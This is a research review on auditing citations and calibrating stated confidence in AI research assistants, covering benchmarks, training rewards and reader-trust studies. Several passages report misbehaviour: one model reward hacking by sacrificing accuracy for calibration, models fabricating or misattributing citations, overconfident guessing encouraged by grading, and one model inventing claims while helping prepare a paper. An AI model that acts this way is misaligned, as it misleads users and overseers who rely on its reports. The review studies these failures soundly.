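For *DeepTRACE* (2026), Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in 2025. For each answer they built two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it. Five of their eight measures come from these grids, and two of those, citation accuracy and citation thoroughness, compare the two grids. The table shows the results for two deep research systems.

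| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | answers to debate questions that give points for only one side | 54.7 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | one-sided answers that also sound completely sure | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | statements that help to answer the question | 87.5 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | listed sources that the answer never cites | 0.0 | 14.5 |
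| Unsupported statements | relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | listed sources needed to support the answer | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | cases of a source supporting a statement in which the answer cites it | 87.5 | 27.1 |

Citation accuracy for the deep research systems ranged from roughly 40 to 80 per cent. It is stricter than citation precision because each source has to support the statement by itself. In the paragraph about the port, source C identifies the malware and source D records who bought it, so neither supports the statement alone. Only A would pass, so citation accuracy would be 1/5 = 0.20, compared with a precision of 0.60. Percentages from different audits are therefore comparable only if the audits define support in the same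 way.

The DeepTRACE figures also need some caution. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3 per cent in the paper's text but 50.3 in its results table. For three of the systems, the relevant and unsupported percentages add up to exactly 100, though the definitions give no reason to expect this. When people repeated 100 of the language model's support judgments, their answers correlated with the model's at only 0.62.

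The result on one-sidedness is useful because one-sided answers can't be detected by checking citation accuracy. One of the debate questions is why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A model could list five reasons, support each with an accurate citation, and leave out all the opposing evidence. This is partly due to the questions, since someone who asks why something is true may only want the reasons for it. But a user who asks a research assistant why a rival attacked the port needs to know if there is good evidence that it didn't.

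#### Sentences without a citation

Writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, deal with this by tracing uncited sentences back to earlier ones. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that sentence *s* depends on, and the sources to check are

sources for *s* = citations in *s* + citations in the sentences that *s* depends on

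Suppose a report cites the incident report for the break-in and a shipping log for the slow cranes, then adds, "The break-in therefore delayed the ships." The last sentence has no citation, but the method checks it against both documents. Each document supports the sentence that cites it, but neither shows that the break-in delayed the ships. A strict judge would reject the effect claim, while a lenient one might accept it because both events are in the sources.

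In tests, DEER's checker was good at judging whether claims were supported, scoring 83 to 92 out of 100 depending on the settings. It was much worse at deciding what to check, scoring 65 to 69 when sorting claims into those with a citation, those with a citation elsewhere in the report, and those that nobody could check.

Han and colleagues also found that a dedicated research mode did not always improve how a model used evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.0 out of 10 for information integrity with ordinary web search and 6.0 in its research mode.

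### Finding where the error began

Even if the page cited for a claim doesn't support it, another page the model read might. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) check for this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, using a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. When the cited page doesn't support a claim, their program searches everything else the system retrieved. It calls the claim misattributed if another page supports it and fabricated if none does.

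OpenAI's deep research fabricated 14.6 per cent of its claims and misattributed 7.5 per cent, while an open-source system from Salesforce fabricated 10.6 per cent and misattributed 21.4 per cent. A single yes-or-no citation score would show that both systems make errors, but not that they need different fixes. A misattributed claim needs a new link, while a fabricated one needs new evidence or must be removed. Zhan and colleagues chose 100 questions likely to cause errors, so these rates are higher than normal use would produce.

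Many research assistants consist of several language-model agents. One searches, others take notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked each agent against the material it had received and sorted its mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination.** The material doesn't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input.** The sentence relies on notes that had no citation.
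- **Uncited output.** The notes had citations, but the agent dropped them.
- **Insufficient citations.** The agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs and dropped others.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Hallucinations made up about 31 per cent of the errors in those reports, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The agents that took notes made mistakes in 70.8 per cent of their sentences, compared with 30.9 per cent for the orchestrator, but Hirsch and colleagues point out that many of the notes never reach the report. Their method may also attribute too many errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error it finds. If a note-taker and the orchestrator both made a mistake on the same claim, only the orchestrator's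 would count.

The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied from a single page, which had problems in 3.8 per cent of cases. Summaries that combined several pages had problems in 62.0 per cent. The researchers therefore gave the orchestrator the copied passages in place of the notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5 to just under 70 per cent. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. Precision also rose, from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent with the copied passages and to 91.0 per cent with the instruction.

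### Did the model rely on the source?

A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then find and cite a page that supports the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the page did not affect what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation as one to a document that the model retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on it.

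They tested Command R+, a model built to answer from documents. After it answered a question with citations, they took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The added phrase had no useful context, so a model that relied on its sources should have ignored it.

The model cited a random document containing the planted phrase 12 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 57 per cent when the phrase was in a document the model had judged relevant but not cited. The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, but the figure applies only to documents with planted phrases, not to ordinary citations. The experiment tested a single model from 2024. It shows that this model sometimes chose citations by matching words, but it doesn't establish where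 the answers came from.

When sources disagree, as they often do about motives, readers have reason to care how a model found the page it cites. If the model first concludes that the rival wanted the customer list and then looks for a page to cite, it will cite one that agrees. The page would support the claim, but the reader would wrongly assume that the model had weighed the evidence. How the model found the page matters less for settled facts, such as the capital of Germany or a theft recorded on a public ledger.

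The opposite error is to use a page without citing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, an analysis of about 14,000 conversations, reports that Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Some of the uncited pages may have added nothing to the answer, but readers can't check any that did.

#### Training models to report what influenced them

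Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell the user which information changed their answer. They gave a model a question with information pointing to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user, then asked the question four times without that information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it had the information and at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the information, or didn't give the suggested answer when it had the information. They left out cases where the model gave the suggested answer in two of the four tries without the information.

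The model also had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. Zhou and colleagues scored this line by averaging the share of influential items that the model named and the share of non-influential items that it left out. For example, GPT-5.5 named 55 per cent of the suggestions that had changed its answer and left out 77 per cent of those that had not, for a score of 0.66. Guessing would score 0.50. None of the 11 leading models they tested did better than GPT-5.5, and nine of them named an influential suggestion in fewer than a third of cases.

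The researchers trained a model on its own answers, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test, so they needed no human labelling. The score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the three other models they trained ended between 0.85 and 0.90. Qwen3-8B also improved from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that matched the suggestion, so its gain can't come only from noticing when the two matched.

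Training the model to admit the influence in its reasoning did not have the same effect. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in the reasoning, which the user doesn't see, and 0.50 in the final answer. Developers who want readers to know what influenced a report therefore have to train the model to disclose those influences in the report.

The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. When a version of Qwen3-8B was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of search tools and other software fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84 and also helped with two kinds the model had not trained on. It barely helped with notes in the instructions that developers give a model before the user's question. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and another AI's answer was the one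 that influenced the response, the trained Qwen models named it less than a tenth of the time.

The experiment used short-answer questions, which mostly avoid a problem that research reports raise. Suppose two news reports each give good evidence of the break-in. If a tester removes either one, the model still has the other and gives the same answer. Zhou and colleagues' rule would class both reports as non-influential, even though the answer would change if both were missing. Good evidence often comes from several sources, so a test for research assistants would have to remove sources in groups. It should also record changes in the model's stated probability, because a source that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 matters even if the answer's wording stays the same.

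### What a yes-or-no label hides

Suppose a port's incident report records that an intruder entered the port's systems on 3 May and that 40 ships left late that week. A research-assistant model cites the report for this sentence: "A rival broke into the port's computers on 3 May to copy its customer list, which delayed 40 ships."

| Claim | Claim type | Support in the incident report |
|---|---|---|
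| Somebody broke into the computers on 3 May | occurrence | full |
| The rival did it | attribution | none |
| The rival wanted the customer list | intent | none |
| The break-in delayed 40 ships | effect | partial: the report records the delay but no cause |

A judge who can only answer yes or no can't record that a source supports the break-in but not the rival, the motive or the effect. A "yes" marks all four as supported, while a "no" gives the sentence the same score as one in which the break-in itself is invented. ALCE's recall measure and Hirsch and colleagues' method both treat partial support as a "no", and the latter counts the sentence as a hallucination.

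Giving each sentence a single support label could mislead an evaluator. Suppose 100 sentences each report an event and give a motive for it. The cited sources support 95 of the events and 20 of the motives, and whenever they support the motive, they also support the event. A strict judge, who requires support for both parts, would report 20 per cent support, which suggests that the model invents most of what it writes. A lenient judge, who accepts support for either part, would report 95 per cent, which suggests that hardly anything is wrong. If the lenient judge's labels were used in training, a model could add a motive to any well-sourced event without penalty. Under the strict judge's labels, it would get no credit for the event unless it removed the motive or found support for it.

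With labels for full, partial and no support, the judge would mark 20 sentences as fully supported, 75 as partially supported and 5 as unsupported. This is more informative because it separates the 75 sentences that need narrowing from the 5 that may need to be deleted. But "partial" doesn't identify which part lacks support, so an evaluator still couldn't tell that the claims about motives were the problem. To show that, the judge has to split each sentence into claims and label each one. It would then find support for 95 per cent of the occurrence claims and 20 per cent of the intent claims.

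Even a label of full support can be misleading if the source only asserts the claim. A newspaper article that states without explanation that the rival wanted the customer list fully supports the model's sentence about the motive, but the article may be based on no more evidence than the model had. For claims about attribution, intent and effect, a judge should therefore record what the source bases the claim on, such as documents, an experiment, a named official's opinion or nothing.

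## Are the confidence levels that models state accurate, and do readers act on them?

Once someone has separated a report's claims and checked their sources, each claim still needs a stated probability, which most of the research calls "confidence".

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a model is to ask for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a typical prompt, which told the model to give "an integer between 0 and 100" for how likely its answer was to be correct. This takes one short request, works with any model and can cover any claim, including one about motive. But the number depends on the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning produced numbers different enough to change which answers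 passed a cut-off. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) likewise warns that a cut-off set with one prompt may not work with another.

A second way is to read the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used these numbers directly. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and calculated

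p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

If a model assigns "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, its confidence in "true" is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This takes little computation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some developers don't provide. The probability of a whole sentence is harder to use because it also depends on the wording. "The rival did it" and "The competitor was responsible" make the same claim but have different probabilities.

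A third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If 8 out of 10 reports attribute a break-in to a rival port, that attribution gets a confidence of 0.8. This requires no special access, but ten research runs cost ten times as much as one. Rewriting the report ten times from the same notes is cheaper, but it doesn't account for the chance that another search would have found different evidence. With either method, a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0 for a wrong answer.

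A program can convert the hedging words in a report into numbers, for example by treating "probably" as 0.7. This takes almost no effort, and readers already do something similar, but it works only if the model uses each word consistently.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that combining stated confidence numbers and agreement in a fixed average did not work reliably across models.

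### How accurate are current models?

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one model from each of six companies on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Each model used software tools to search a folder, then gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean version, and the whole collection in the buried version. Each model tried every question three times in each version.

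The table compares the average stated confidence with the percentage of answers that were right. The averages combine the confidence groups that Sánchez published and leave out 14 answers without a numerical confidence level.

| Model | Clean: stated | Clean: right | Buried: stated | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 82.9 | 97.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 80.5 |
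| GLM-5.3 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 72.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.6 | 82.9 | 94.5 | 74.0 |

On clean evidence, Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 were close to calibrated, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or above and was right 83 per cent of the time. On buried evidence, which is more like real research, all six models were overconfident by about 8 to 21 points.

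Overconfident ratings can still help a reader decide which answers to check. When the evidence was buried, Qwen3.8-Max was wrong on all ten answers it rated below 60 and right on 93 per cent of those it rated 90 or above. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings were much less useful, because it rated 22 of its 26 wrong answers at 90 or above.

The models were probably less overconfident than the table suggests. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and two of the 41 questions were defective. In the original scoring, 72 per cent of the wrong answers on buried evidence had a stated confidence of 80 or more. In a provisional re-scoring, the share fell to about 50 per cent. Sánchez does not rank the models by accuracy, since chance could explain most of the differences.

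Although Fable 5 was well calibrated on test questions, it invented three claims about the study while helping Sánchez prepare the paper, and presented them in the same confident tone as accurate tables of results. This is only one case, but a single rating for a whole answer would hide this kind of mixture of accurate and invented content.

### Does searching make models overconfident?

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether the tools a model uses affect its confidence. They compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without tools, one was prompted to use a tool, and one was trained to use it through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs Python code for mathematics.

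The researchers then took the questions that all three versions got wrong and averaged the stated probabilities. Lower is better here.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
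| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code made it less confident in them, but the model still gave them a probability of almost 0.9.

Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may take any results as support for its answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The two tools were used on different subjects, and the model's confidence in mathematics started at about 0.97, so it could hardly rise. A more direct test would check whether the model's confidence fell when the search engine reported that it had found nothing relevant.

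#### The training remedy

The researchers next trained three small models to search, answer and state a probability, with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. One version of the reward was

R = c − λ(q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated probability, and λ sets the weight on calibration. With λ = 1, this reward gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. If a model has a 0.2 chance of being right and states that probability, its expected reward is only 0.04. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a probability of 0, its reward is 0, which is only slightly less.

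The results suggest that some models learned to earn reward without doing the intended task. Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent. Xuan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

Their own design, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

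- **Right answer:** 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- **Wrong answer:** −β₂q²

With both weights set to 1, the expected reward for a model with a 0.2 chance of being right is now 0.24, so trying is clearly worthwhile. When the weights are equal, MSCR is equivalent to the first reward with a bigger bonus for being right, and a model still does best by stating its actual probability. Unequal weights would remove that incentive. For example, if β₂ were twice β₁, a model with a 0.5 chance of being right would do best by stating 0.33.

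The table shows accuracy (in per cent) and calibration error on SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions the researchers did not use in training.

| Model | Ordinary training: accuracy | Error | λ = 1: accuracy | Error | MSCR: accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 0.610 | 21.2 | 0.027 | 36.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 0.441 | 24.4 | 0.050 | 40.9 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 | 0.287 | 33.1 | 0.036 | 41.8 | 0.106 |

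MSCR removed about two thirds of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, for example from 0.70 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-3B. With code as the tool, it reduced calibration error on MATH-500 from 0.151 to 0.057, but on the much harder AIME 2025 problems the error was still 0.519.

These models gave short answers and are far smaller than the ones in commercial research assistants. Xuan and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for reports.

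### Rating each claim

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tried to give each claim in an answer its own probability. A language model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, and each claim gets

score = α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is a stated confidence or, for open models, an average token probability. The weight α can differ between models. A final step uses separate questions to rescale the scores so that claims scored near 0.9 should be right about nine times in ten.

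The table compares the method's calibration error with that of two simpler methods that use the token probabilities of the whole answer, one with rescaling and one without.

| Model and questions | Claim-level method | Whole answer | Whole answer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.412 | 0.277 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
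| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

The claim-level method was clearly better only in the first row, for GPT-4o. Even there, its confidence levels were right on average but less useful for finding false claims. Its discrimination was 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the simpler methods, and its Brier score was also worse, at 0.208 compared with 0.163 for the plain whole-answer method.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o had often learned the misconception, so it repeated the mistake when asked to verify its own claim. A method in which one model cross-examines another did much better, with an error of 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need cross-examination or outside evidence, because a model's confidence alone is unreliable.

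### Do hedging words match a model's uncertainty?

If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, it would mislead people, but a program could still translate the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models gave such words consistent meanings of their own across 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged this share over all of a model's sentences with "perhaps" to get the confidence level that "perhaps" represents for that model.

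The confidence values assigned to words were fairly stable within one set of questions. They differed from the model's measured confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a word that corresponded to 0.7 confidence on one subject could easily correspond to 0.45 on another.

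Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for one small model. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but they have little reason to read much into its choice of "likely" over "probably".

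Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite step, turning known numbers into words. They gave nine models sets of 100 predicted probabilities for events such as a flood. Each model had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A perfect score of 1 meant that the model used every term and always matched stronger terms to higher values.

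GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for certainty. The models described nearly everything with a few middling terms such as "somewhat certain". The test varied the amount of evidence behind an estimate, which is also the difference between an analyst who has seen 5 similar attacks and one who has seen 500. If models can't express that difference, they will have trouble reporting a confidence level alongside a probability.

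However, the certainty test may have been too harsh. Even the least certain predictions varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a sensible person might also have used only two or three of the terms. When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Giving the models the summary statistics didn't improve their choices, which suggests that they have trouble with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

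### Why results on short questions don't carry over to reports

If a report makes 200 claims and each has a 0.95 chance of being true, about ten will be false. Good calibration can be enough for someone who asks a single question, but the reader of a report also needs good discrimination, meaning confidence levels that help identify which claims are false.

Errors in a report also tend to come in groups. Suppose 100 claims each have a 0.9 chance of being true. If they are independent, the report will contain about ten errors and almost certainly at least one. If instead the claims form five groups of 20, and the claims in each group are all true or all false because they rely on the same source, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 59 per cent chance of no errors and a 41 per cent chance of at least 20. The stated probabilities are equally well calibrated in both cases, so readers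 also need to know which claims share a source to judge the risk.

A second model is only a partly independent check. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 in the provisional re-scoring.

Scoring is also harder for claims about intent or effect, because many of them have no agreed answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that incomplete or disputed reference answers considerably distort calibration estimates.

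Repeated sampling is least trustworthy for unproven claims that many sources repeat. If most news articles about a theft give the same unproven motive, a model may repeat it in all ten runs and get an agreement score of 1.0. That score would measure how widely journalists share the assumption.

### What readers do with the information

In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people read a model's explanation of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who did not see those probabilities, scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and explanations from newer models may differ.

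In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Readers trusted long explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The opening phrases also affected their trust. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This suggests that accurate wording helps, although the researchers did not test it in a new trial.

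It did not lead to better answers, though. In the multiple-choice tests, people also answered the questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases and the model in 39 per cent. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not necessarily know a better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding, that showing confidence scores made people's trust more accurate but not their decisions.

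A reader who can look things up should benefit more from stated confidence levels. Suppose 30 of a report's 200 claims are false, and the reader has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would uncover about three false claims. If half of the 20 claims with the lowest stated confidence are false, checking those would uncover ten.

#### Marking statements one by one

Readers may also just trust a marked-up report less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 Americans, on nine topics such as vaccines and gun control. One group saw individual statements highlighted in green or orange. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Another group saw references. Everyone rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

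Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points compared with the plain AI answer, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. References raised trust by 0.09 points, with no detectable difference when one of them was broken or irrelevant.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but no one in the experiment saw answers with only green highlighting; the highlighted answers had either both colours or only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers, so they account for most of the overall drop unless they were a small minority. Lower trust may also have been the right response, because the researchers put orange on statements that they knew had conflicting evidence online. The experiment did not test a model's own probabilities, because the researchers added the colours by hand to show what a search had found.

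*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI system's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The tool displayed evidence, not probabilities, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a separate confidence rating for each claim. Researchers testing this would need to count how many false claims readers reject and how many true ones they accept, since a fall in trust could mean that readers are doubting true and false claims alike.

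## Can training make stated probabilities accurate?

Training can make a model's stated probabilities much more accurate on questions like the ones it trained on, and somewhat more accurate on others. But the most common training method rewards a model only for right answers, which encourages it to guess and sound certain.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a research-assistant model is asked why a rival broke into a port's computers, and the evidence gives a 0.2 chance that the rival wanted the customer list. A grader gives 1 point for the right motive and 0 for anything else. Naming the customer list scores 0.2 points on average, while answering "the motive is unknown" always scores 0. This grading therefore rewards the model for naming a motive, however weak the evidence is.

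In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that "I don't know" is never the best choice under any grader that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave a little. Developers use such scores to decide which models and training methods to keep. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing conclusive.

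In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8 per cent right against o4-mini's 20.2.

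Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake costs. If it should answer only when it is more than *t* sure, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one with a 0.7 chance expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline.

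In this test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when the penalty for each mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. It helped to have the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this safeguard looked harmful because it cut Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. With an announced penalty of 1 point, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

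A threshold determines only whether the model answers. A user who asks about a motive usually wants to hear the leading explanation even if it is doubtful, so the model also needs to state how probable that explanation is.

### A reward for honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It keeps the point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated probability:

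R = c − (q − c)²

As in Xuan and colleagues' version, which is the same when λ = 1, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. An honest model therefore gets the highest expected reward, and that reward is p². For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

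| Stated probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

Because the expected reward, p², rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Squared error alone would not have this effect, because a model that honestly stated a 0.6 chance of being right would score −0.24 on average, while one that knowingly gave a wrong answer and stated a probability of 0 would get a perfect score of 0. RLCR also gives 0 for the knowingly wrong answer, but the honest attempt earns 0.36 on average.

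#### Results inside and outside the training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

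| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to rate answers | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

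The model with the right-or-wrong reward was correct 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These two figures add up to 1, so it must have claimed near-certainty for almost every answer. Its discrimination of 0.50 means its stated probabilities carried no information about which answers were wrong.

RLCR corrected most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. But a model with the same accuracy as RLCR that always stated a probability of 0.62 would score about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part came from learning which answers were more likely to be wrong.

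On the other sets, an error of 0.21 is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the probabilities for competing answers often added up to more than 1. A research assistant with this fault might put the chance that a rival port was behind a break-in at 0.7 in one run, and the chance that a criminal gang was behind it at 0.6 in another.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. The error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward. Starting with 500 worked examples of how to reason about uncertainty lowered the errors to 0.08 and 0.18, but it also cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

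The reward mattered much more than the prompt. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

One weakness of the method is that a model learns only from the probabilities it writes during training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). The model answers each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. If all of them state 0.9 or more, training never rewards 0.4, even if 0.4 would have earned a higher reward. Researchers are trying several changes. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a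 readout that training can adjust directly.

### Rewards that a model can game

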